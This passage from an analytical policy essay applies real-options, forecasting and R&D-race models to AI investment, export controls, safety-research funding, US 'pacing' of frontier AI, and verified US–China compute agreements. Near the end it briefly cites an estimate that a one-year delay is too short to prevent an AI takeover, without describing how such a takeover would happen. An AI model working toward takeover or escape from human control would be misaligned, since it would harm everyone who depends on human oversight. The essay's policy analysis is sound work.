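| 40% | 4% | $3.73 |
| 40% | 20% | $1.46 |

Uncertainty makes waiting more attractive, but less so when investors stand to lose more by delaying. People who expect a short race can therefore accept that AI investment is very risky and still invest at once, because they think they would lose a lot by waiting a year.

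The formula requires the volatility of the project's value, which is hard to estimate for a boom only a few years old. It also assumes that this value moves smoothly, without sudden crashes, and that the opportunity will still be there after the wait, although a rival may take it first.

### Tying scenarios to short-range questions

Scenarios help planners imagine different futures but do not show which one is becoming more likely. Short-range forecasts can be scored, but each covers only a small part of the future. In a 2020 article in Foreign Affairs, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining the two. Planners would write several long-range scenarios, then look for questions about the near future whose answers would differ from one scenario to another. Forecasters would answer these questions, and planners would use the forecasts and outcomes to update how likely they consider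 each scenario.

Suppose the planner starts at even odds and finds a question about 2028 whose answer will be yes in 60% of short races and 30% of long ones. A yes raises the chance of a short race to 67%, which makes sprint the best choice. A no lowers it to 36%, which favours endure. Waiting for the answer is worth only 0.25, a tenth of the value of perfect knowledge. A second question, equally informative and independent of the first, raises the value to about 0.57. This is a reason to use groups of questions, although questions about the same industry will rarely be independent.

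The 60% and 30% are the weak point, because there is no set of finished AI races from which to measure them. Planners have to judge how strongly an answer in 2028 bears on 2050, and getting the short-range questions right does not show that this judgement is right. Sarma and colleagues still recommend regular tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, because these at least produce forecasts that researchers can score.

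More broadly, they advise using forecasts of artificial general intelligence to build scenarios, not as dates to plan around. They compare this to military planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They separate policies that are useful whenever advanced AI arrives, such as technical expertise in government, from policies that make sense only for some arrival dates. This is a sensible first division, but they don't calculate how much to spend on the first kind. Almost any investment has some value in every scenario, so planners with a limited budget still need to compare how much value each one provides.

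### Data centres with ageing chips

The assets in a data centre last for very different lengths of time. If chips last six years, those bought in 2026 will need replacing by 2032, so buying them is a bet on a short race. A race that lasts until 2050 would require about four generations of chips, but the land and power connection could stay the same.

Because chips have shorter lives, they also earn their income sooner. Suppose a chip's income falls by a factor of 1.4 each year, the rate at which price-performance improves. A chip that lasts six years would then earn a third of its total income in the first year and 56% in the first two. A building that earns a steady rent for 20 years would earn only 10% of its total in the first two. If the race ended early, the building's owner would therefore lose a larger share of its cost than the chip's owner would, unless someone else could use the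 building.

When customers are already paying, waiting to buy chips loses so much income that option value rarely justifies a delay. Option value does justify ordering in small batches, since a company can cancel the next batch but can't get its money back for the last one. Companies can often reserve land and a grid connection years before they commit to a building. Such a reservation is close to a pure option because it costs little to hold and is valuable if the race continues. A robust analysis would test the whole plan against a fall in demand, late chip deliveries and a jump in power prices, including cases where these happen together.

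### Export controls

The same difference in lifetimes applies to export controls. A chip sold to China in 2026 adds to the country's computing power until about 2032, so controls on chips matter most if the race is short. Chipmaking machines stay in use much longer, and their users keep the experience they gain, so controls on machines matter more if the race is long.

Option value gives a government some reason to wait before allowing a large sale, because it can approve the sale next year but can't recall three million chips once they have been sold. However, keeping controls is not fully reversible either. If controls lead China to build its own suppliers, lifting them later won't make those suppliers disappear. How China would react is a separate question from how long the race will last.

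A robust analysis of export controls would vary the amount of smuggling, China's progress in memory and chip printing, and the arrival date of advanced AI. It would report several outcomes, such as the compute ratio, the gap between models in months, and the income of American chip companies. Officials who disagree about how much each outcome matters could still find a policy that does tolerably well on all of them. The analysis would probably be most useful for showing when a control fails, for example when the race is long and Chinese suppliers catch up quickly.

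An adaptive plan should also state whether the limit changes over time, because a fixed limit becomes stricter as chips improve, even if no one decides to tighten it. If the best chips improve 1.4-fold a year, a limit set at the performance of today's best chip will, after five years, allow only chips with less than a fifth of the performance of the best chip at that time.

### Safety research for early or late arrival

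Some safety research produces results quickly, such as testing current models or monitoring AI agents. Other work takes longer, such as developing new theory or training researchers. How a funder should divide money between the two depends on how likely advanced AI is to arrive early and on how quickly extra money becomes less useful.

Suppose the chance of early arrival is 30% (an invented figure) and each kind of research helps only in the case it is meant for. The funder maximises 0.3 × f(s) + 0.7 × f(1 − s), where s is the share of money spent on research for early arrival and f is the benefit from a given amount of money. In the last column, research for early arrival is worth twice as much.

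| Benefit from extra money | Share for early arrival | Share if that research counts double |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0% | 0% |
| Grows with the square root of spending | 16% | 42% |
| Grows with the logarithm of spending | 30% | 46% |

One reason to count the early case double is that only today's researchers can prepare for it, while other people will have years to do the remaining research if AI arrives late. A reason not to is that some slow work has to start now to be ready even in the 2040s. The table also shows that a funder who expects late arrival should still spend a lot on the early case if the first projects in each field are much more useful than later ones.

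Sarma and colleagues recommend planning security measures for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would do much more harm than preparing too soon. If preparation costs C and prevents a loss of L only when AI arrives early, it is worthwhile when the chance of early arrival exceeds C/L, or 5% if the loss is 20 times the cost. They also give the counterargument that this reasoning can justify almost any spending if someone imagines a large enough loss, and that it ignores less visible harms, such as regulation discouraging research. They accept that many preparations would not be ready in time if AI arrived within a few years. A funder who takes short timelines seriously should therefore prefer projects that can finish within a year or two.

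### Proposed signposts

The signposts in this table are proposals, and so are the values that trigger a review. None of them comes from the sources.

| Decision | Proposed signpost | Value that triggers a review | Change to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Rent for an hour of a given chip | Falls more than 45% in a year | Postpone the next batch of chips |
| Data centres | Share of the company's chips in use | Below 60% for two quarters | Stop new buildings, keep land and grid rights |
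| Export controls | Chinese output of high-bandwidth memory | Enough for a million of Huawei's AI chips a year | Check whether memory controls still work |
| Export controls | Gap between the best US and Chinese models | Average below 3 months for a year | Compare tighter enforcement with relaxation |
| Safety research | Software tasks AI completes with 80% reliability | Tasks that take a person a month | Move money to work that pays off quickly |
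| Safety research | The same measurement | No growth for 18 months | Move money to slower work |

If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, normal progress alone should lower rents by about 29% a year, so only a much larger fall in the rent signpost suggests weak demand. The proposed value for the memory signpost is about four times the number of chips that Huawei could equip with Chinese memory in 2026.

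A signpost also needs a definition that people cannot reinterpret later. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's September figure of 26% is about half that threshold, but it counts supervised work and uses Anthropic's own scale. Depending on what "substantially" means, the true figure could be much higher or close to zero. The threshold could serve as a trigger only after an independent organisation applied one definition to several developers.

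False alarms are another reason to start with a review. If a yearly signpost has a 10% chance of giving a false alarm, and errors in different years are independent, it has a 65% chance of giving at least one in ten years. Waiting for two alarms in a row reduces this to 8%, but it delays the response to a real change by a year. That delay matters little to a funder of basic research but may matter a lot to a company about to order chips.

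## How rivals' decisions change the calculation

The earlier example left out rivals. In it, a planner who waited until the length of the race became clear could expect 9.5 minus the loss from starting late, while a staged plan begun at once was worth 7. Suppose starting late reduces the payoff by 1, so that waiting is worth 8.5 without rivals, but there is a chance q that a rival takes the whole prize in the meantime and leaves the planner with nothing. Waiting is then worth 8.5 × (1 − q), which is more than 7 only if q is below about 18%.

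### Waiting when a rival may move first

Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, added a rival to the theory of option value. Two companies can each pay a fixed cost to start a research project, which then has a constant chance per year of making a discovery. The first to make a discovery wins a patent, whose value fluctuates randomly, and the other gets nothing. A company without a rival should follow Dixit and Pindyck's rule, which in one earlier example meant waiting until the project was worth $3.73 for every dollar it cost. But if whoever starts first is certain to get everything, each company wants to start just before the other. One of them will then invest as soon as the project is worth slightly more than it costs, and waiting no longer has any value.

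Starting first doesn't guarantee winning in Weeds's model, and how much a head start helps depends on how quickly discoveries come. At a discovery rate of 0.05 a year, a company with a two-year head start has only about a 10% chance of making the discovery before its rival begins. At a rate of 0.5, the chance is 63%.

In the model's second possible outcome, both companies wait longer than a company without a rival would. Once one company starts, its rival has less to gain by waiting and soon follows, leaving both in an expensive race, so each may prefer to hold back. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone breaks away near the end. The surge in AI spending after ChatGPT's release resembles such a break, although customer demand could also explain it.

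A planner can wait for information if it will arrive before the rival could overtake. Waiting also loses the planner less if the rival learns from the planner's models, because the rival has less to learn from when the planner slows down. And if there is no single prize, the planner loses less by coming second. In the opening example, if the planner loses 3 instead of everything when a rival moves early, waiting is worth 8.5 − 3q and beats the staged plan for any q below 50%.

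### Research that may never succeed

Rivals also learn from how the race goes. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, studied a race in which nobody knows how hard the discovery is. In a later model of such a race, Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning*, found that companies become more pessimistic as time passes without success, so they cut their research spending and may leave the race.

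As an illustration, suppose a company thinks there is an 80% chance that a discovery is possible and will come at a rate of 0.2 a year, and a 20% chance that it will never come. After t years without success, its belief that the discovery is possible is

0.8e^(−0.2t) / (0.8e^(−0.2t) + 0.2)

The company's belief that the problem can be solved falls to 60% after five years without success and 35% after ten. If the prize is worth ten times the yearly cost of research, the company should continue only while its belief times 0.2 times 10 exceeds 1. Its belief must therefore stay above 50%, so it should give up after about seven years. If two companies work independently and see each other fail, belief falls to 35% after five years and 7% after ten. Malueg and Tsutsui found that more competitors tend to make each company spend more at any given level of belief. But the number of companies also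 affects how quickly beliefs change, so a larger field doesn't always mean more research at a given date.

In Choi's model, a rival's partial success has two opposite effects on a company. It lowers the company's chance of winning by putting the rival ahead, but it also suggests that the problem is easier than the company feared. Suppose that, if the discovery is possible, the company has a 50% chance of winning when the two are level and a 30% chance when it is one stage behind. The rival then completes a stage, which proves that the discovery is possible. If the company had been 80% sure of that, its chance of winning falls from 40% to 30%, but if it had been 35% sure, its chance rises from 17.5% to 30% and it has good reason to try harder. Choi suggests that the model may explain why companies sometimes shelve innovations, presumably to avoid revealing to rivals that a problem has a solution.

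AI development produces partial successes every few months, so developers rarely go ten years without encouraging news. When DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that rivalled the best American ones, the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Partial successes also earn money. If sales covered half the research costs in the earlier illustration, the company should stay until its belief fell to 25%, which would take 12 years instead of seven. A company could therefore stay in the race long after it had stopped expecting the final prize. However, steady progress on tests shows only that the next step was possible and doesn't prove that a decisive system is.

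Knowledge from past research gives followers another reason to stay in the race. In many older models, a company's chance of success depends only on what it spends today. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, included past research as well and found that under some conditions the company that is behind works to catch up. A large gap is therefore not enough reason to forecast that the weaker side will drop out.

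### Choosing how safe to be

So far the rivals have chosen only when to start and when to stop. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams also choose how careful to be. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner builds the first powerful AI, which avoids disaster with probability s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at full enmity (e = 1) a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

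Suppose two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can win by choosing anything just below 0.3, and it prefers a 30% chance of a safe victory to losing. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.2, where the follower could win only with no safety. In general, if the leader is ahead by Δ and the teams' enmity is e, the winner's safety is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, so two closely matched teams end up with almost no safety.

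If the teams know nothing about capabilities, even their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(n × e), again capped at 1. The table gives the average risk of disaster for two teams with full enmity. A large μ means skill matters more than risk-taking.

| Range of capabilities (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
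| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In this model, more knowledge never makes the race safer. A team that knows its rival is just behind also knows that a small cut in safety can decide the race, whereas the same cut improves a team's chances only slightly if it doesn't know how close its rival is. Adding teams also increases the danger. With five teams and μ = 1, the risk is 80% without information and 83% with full information. Halving the enmity between two fully informed teams with μ = 1 reduces the risk from 67% to 42%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study a promise by companies to give away part of any extreme profits from AI. Such a promise makes losing less bad, much as lower enmity does.

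In contrast, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that public information on balance makes a race safer than private information does. The exception is a highly decisive race, in which a small lead makes victory much more likely. States that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners to win.

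The difference comes mainly from how each model determines the winner. In *Racing to the precipice*, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues vary how much a better performance raises the probability of winning. If two equal rivals with full enmity both choose a safety level of 0.8, each has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If one then lowers its safety to 0.7 and the higher score always wins, its expected value rises to 0.70. If lowering safety only raises its chance of winning from 50% to 55%, its expected value falls to 0.385, so it has no reason to do so.

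In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider disasters caused by losers. For that case, their summary, *Information in risky technology races*, recommends that policymakers pay more attention to highly capable actors, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. It also says that public knowledge of capabilities is beneficial in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, and warns against relying too heavily on any one model, including its own.

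For AI, the value of publishing the gap between rivals therefore depends on whether the race has a finish line. If Furman is right that it doesn't, knowing the gap should make rivals calmer. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, precise measurements of a narrow gap could encourage both sides to take risks.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes conditions in which the size of a possible disaster does not affect the decision to race. Suppose one side or the other is certain to deploy a dangerous system, and the expected damage D is the same for everyone whoever does it. Let W be the payoff from deploying first, before counting the damage, and L the payoff from letting the rival do so. The two options are worth W − D and L − D, so D cancels out when they are compared. D does matter if restraint by one side might lead the other to hold back. In an invented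 example, W is 10, L is −10, and nobody gains or loses if both wait. With D at 100, waiting is better if the chance that the rival also waits is above 18%. With D at 20, that chance must be above 67%. A government that treats its rival's behaviour as fixed will therefore find racing more attractive than one that thinks it can influence the rival.

The size of the gap matters in a different way in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of states deploying risky technology. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower uses the risky technology only if it catches up. The dangerous case is a follower that is both capable and very hostile.

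### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

In October 2026, Parrack argued that the United States could slow frontier development without losing its advantage over China. Parrack calls this pacing: deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping its compute, while companies continue to deploy AI. Parrack assumes the safety benefits and examines only how pacing would affect the American position.

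One premise is that pacing may not slow labs much overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks. This evidence comes from one company, and the setbacks were much shorter than the delays some proposals aim for. Parrack also argues that pacing would give American labs time to protect themselves against spies, since the labs are not on course to withstand attacks by a state.

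The most important premises concern compute. Because not all research can be done in parallel, Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart would do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If the American lab gave up part of its lead to improve safety, it could then match the Chinese lab's research speed with a fraction of its own compute, or use twice as much compute on research as the Chinese lab and still have some left.

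Finally, Parrack treats the United States' nine-to-one advantage in AI workers as a minimum. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left to run AI workers and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Military and economic strength would then depend less on having the best model.

The premise about research speed most clearly depends on a long-range forecast, because it holds only if the compute advantage lasts as long as the pacing does. Parrack's figures imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. The table uses that relation to show how much faster research would be at a lab that starts with 3.5 times its rival's compute.

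| Yearly growth factor of Chinese lab ÷ American lab | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.0 times | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 1.10 | 1.7 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 1.25 | 1.5 times | 1.1 times | 0.6 times |

A two-year slowdown looks tolerable in every row. Whether one lasting until the mid-2030s would be tolerable depends on Chinese chip production, which forecasters disagree about. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which made a similar argument in November 2025, reports that China expects to need ten years to catch up in chips. The claim about AI workers holds only if the national ratio also lasts and extra AI workers remain valuable.

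The first of three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. CSIS adds that one Chinese lab could keep up without China matching total US compute. If a leading Chinese lab had a third of the country's compute (an invented share), pooling would triple the lab's compute. The American lab would then have about 1.2 times as much compute as the Chinese lab, down from 3.5 times, and its research would be only about 8% faster. Pooling would be hard to hide, and the United States could respond by ending its own cap, but it would also need time to combine several companies' chips and staff.

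Export controls might also fail while the United States was slowing down. The sale of three million H200 chips considered earlier would reduce the national compute ratio from about seven to about three. If the ratio between individual labs fell in proportion, the American lab's research would be only about 1.2 times as fast as its rival's. A government that relied on its compute advantage to slow down safely would therefore have to keep export controls in place throughout the slowdown.

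The last objection is that the United States might accidentally lose its lead. That risk depends largely on how much Chinese developers rely on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which builds on Parrack's work, estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models. It concludes that limits on research inputs would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Longer delays before public release might leave the gap unchanged, because Chinese developers would also wait longer for new models to copy. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, also expect a domestic slowdown to slow China, since its companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

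American efforts to stop copying would weaken this reply. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards hold, the American lead should grow, but Chinese developers will no longer slow down when American ones do. If American research then ran at half speed for a year while Chinese research continued at full speed, the United States would lose six months of its lead. That would leave seven months of a 13-month lead, but only one month of a seven-month lead. A slowdown would therefore be most dangerous soon after the safeguards start to work, before the American lead has grown.

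Estimates of relative compute also differ. ChinaTalk uses an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American labs have roughly 16 times the compute of Chinese labs, while Parrack uses 3.5 times. The larger figure may compare whole groups of labs. If it applied to individual labs, Parrack's argument would be much stronger.

Others doubt that the United States should or will accept such an argument. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, puts the US lead at six to nine months and says that "every month counts". josefely (2026) argues in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that a unilateral slowdown doesn't work. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. The policies she looked at implied that a larger lead is always better.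 She thinks the obstacle is mostly psychological, because people who fear losing the race can always find another field in which China seems to be gaining. If she is right, a better estimate of the compute ratio will persuade few people.

Parrack's assumption that slower development is safer also needs some support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the danger of having a powerful model in use, which accumulates every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which accumulates with each gain in capability. Developers who slow down know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but they spend more months there. For example, a 1% monthly chance of catastrophe adds up to about 11% over a year. If a slowdown doubles the time at that level to two years, safety research must more than halve the monthly danger to reduce the total. However,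 any gain in safety knowledge reduces the danger from training stronger models.

### Agreements that need less foresight

A country that slows down alone has to predict what its rival will do for as long as the slowdown lasts, but under a verified agreement it only has to predict how far the rival could get before a violation was detected. Suppose both sides agree to run research at half speed, and the leader is seven months ahead. If the follower secretly returns to full speed, it gains half a month on the leader every month and draws level after 14 months. Inspections that detect the violation within six months would leave the leader at least four months ahead, whatever happens to chip production in the 2030s.

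Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. An adjustable cap would then limit the share of compute used for research on new capabilities. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the time to build a more durable arrangement.

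In their sample disclosure, a company uses 64% of its compute for such research. If a Chinese lab also used 64%, an American lab with 3.5 times as much total compute could cut its own share to about 18% and still have as much research compute. A unilateral cap of 15% would leave the American lab slightly behind, at least on Parrack's figures. If an agreement applied the same cap to both labs, the American lab would keep its full advantage.

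Such a cap is reversible because a government can raise it within days if the other side cheats, but the two sides would not return to the same situation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that a lab that slows down or pauses reaches each later level of capability with more compute than it would otherwise have had. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a lab has about six times as much after two years and could do research about 2.5 times as fast. In the example with the seven-month lead, a follower that broke the agreement after two years would catch up in five or six months instead of 14. Inspectors would have to detect cheating faster every year unless the agreement also limited new chips.

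Agreed triggers let both sides postpone a slowdown until evidence shows they need one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a pause suggests a mutual red line that would start the pause and green lines that would end it once adequate controls existed. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want governments to specify in advance when automated AI research would pose severe risks. If the research crossed that threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to safety and wider use of existing AI. They favour preparations that governments would have little reason to regret even if automated research never became dangerous, including faster work on verification.

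Verification and triggers both have practical problems. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, which has assessed AI risk for the US government, told Shapira that the technology to confidently verify that China had stopped does not yet exist. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. A trigger based on compute use would avoid part of this objection but would miss gains from better algorithms.

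Triggers can also help governments with different forecasts reach an agreement. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 60% chance that AI research becomes dangerous by 2030, and China thinks the chance is 10%. Each side loses 10 by pausing but avoids a loss of 30 if the danger is real. An immediate pause is worth 0.6 × 30 − 10 = 8 to the United States but 0.1 × 30 − 10 = −7 to China, so China refuses. A pause that begins only if the danger appears is worth 0.6 × (30 − 10) = 12 to the United States and 0.1 × (30 − 10) = 2 to China, so both can sign. The numbers are invented, and they apply to a trigger that works in time and never gives a false alarm. If the burden of inspections on China exceeds 2, it will refuse this agreement too.

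Disagreement about the future balance of power is harder to solve. Suppose the two governments negotiate a fixed ratio of American to Chinese compute. Without an agreement, the United States expects a ratio of 12 to 1 in 2035, and China expects 3 to 1. The United States would reject any ratio below 12 to 1 and China would reject any above 3 to 1, so no ratio is acceptable to both. If each were instead pessimistic about its own prospects, with the United States expecting 3 to 1 and China expecting 12 to 1, both would accept any ratio in between. The governments could avoid negotiating a ratio by capping the share of its compute that each country uses for frontier research, but China could object that 15% of American compute is still nine times as much as 15% of its own.

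*The IAEA Solution* describes a deal in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the deal works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. Two governments that disagree about how quickly the gap is changing may therefore also disagree about whether such a deal is still possible.
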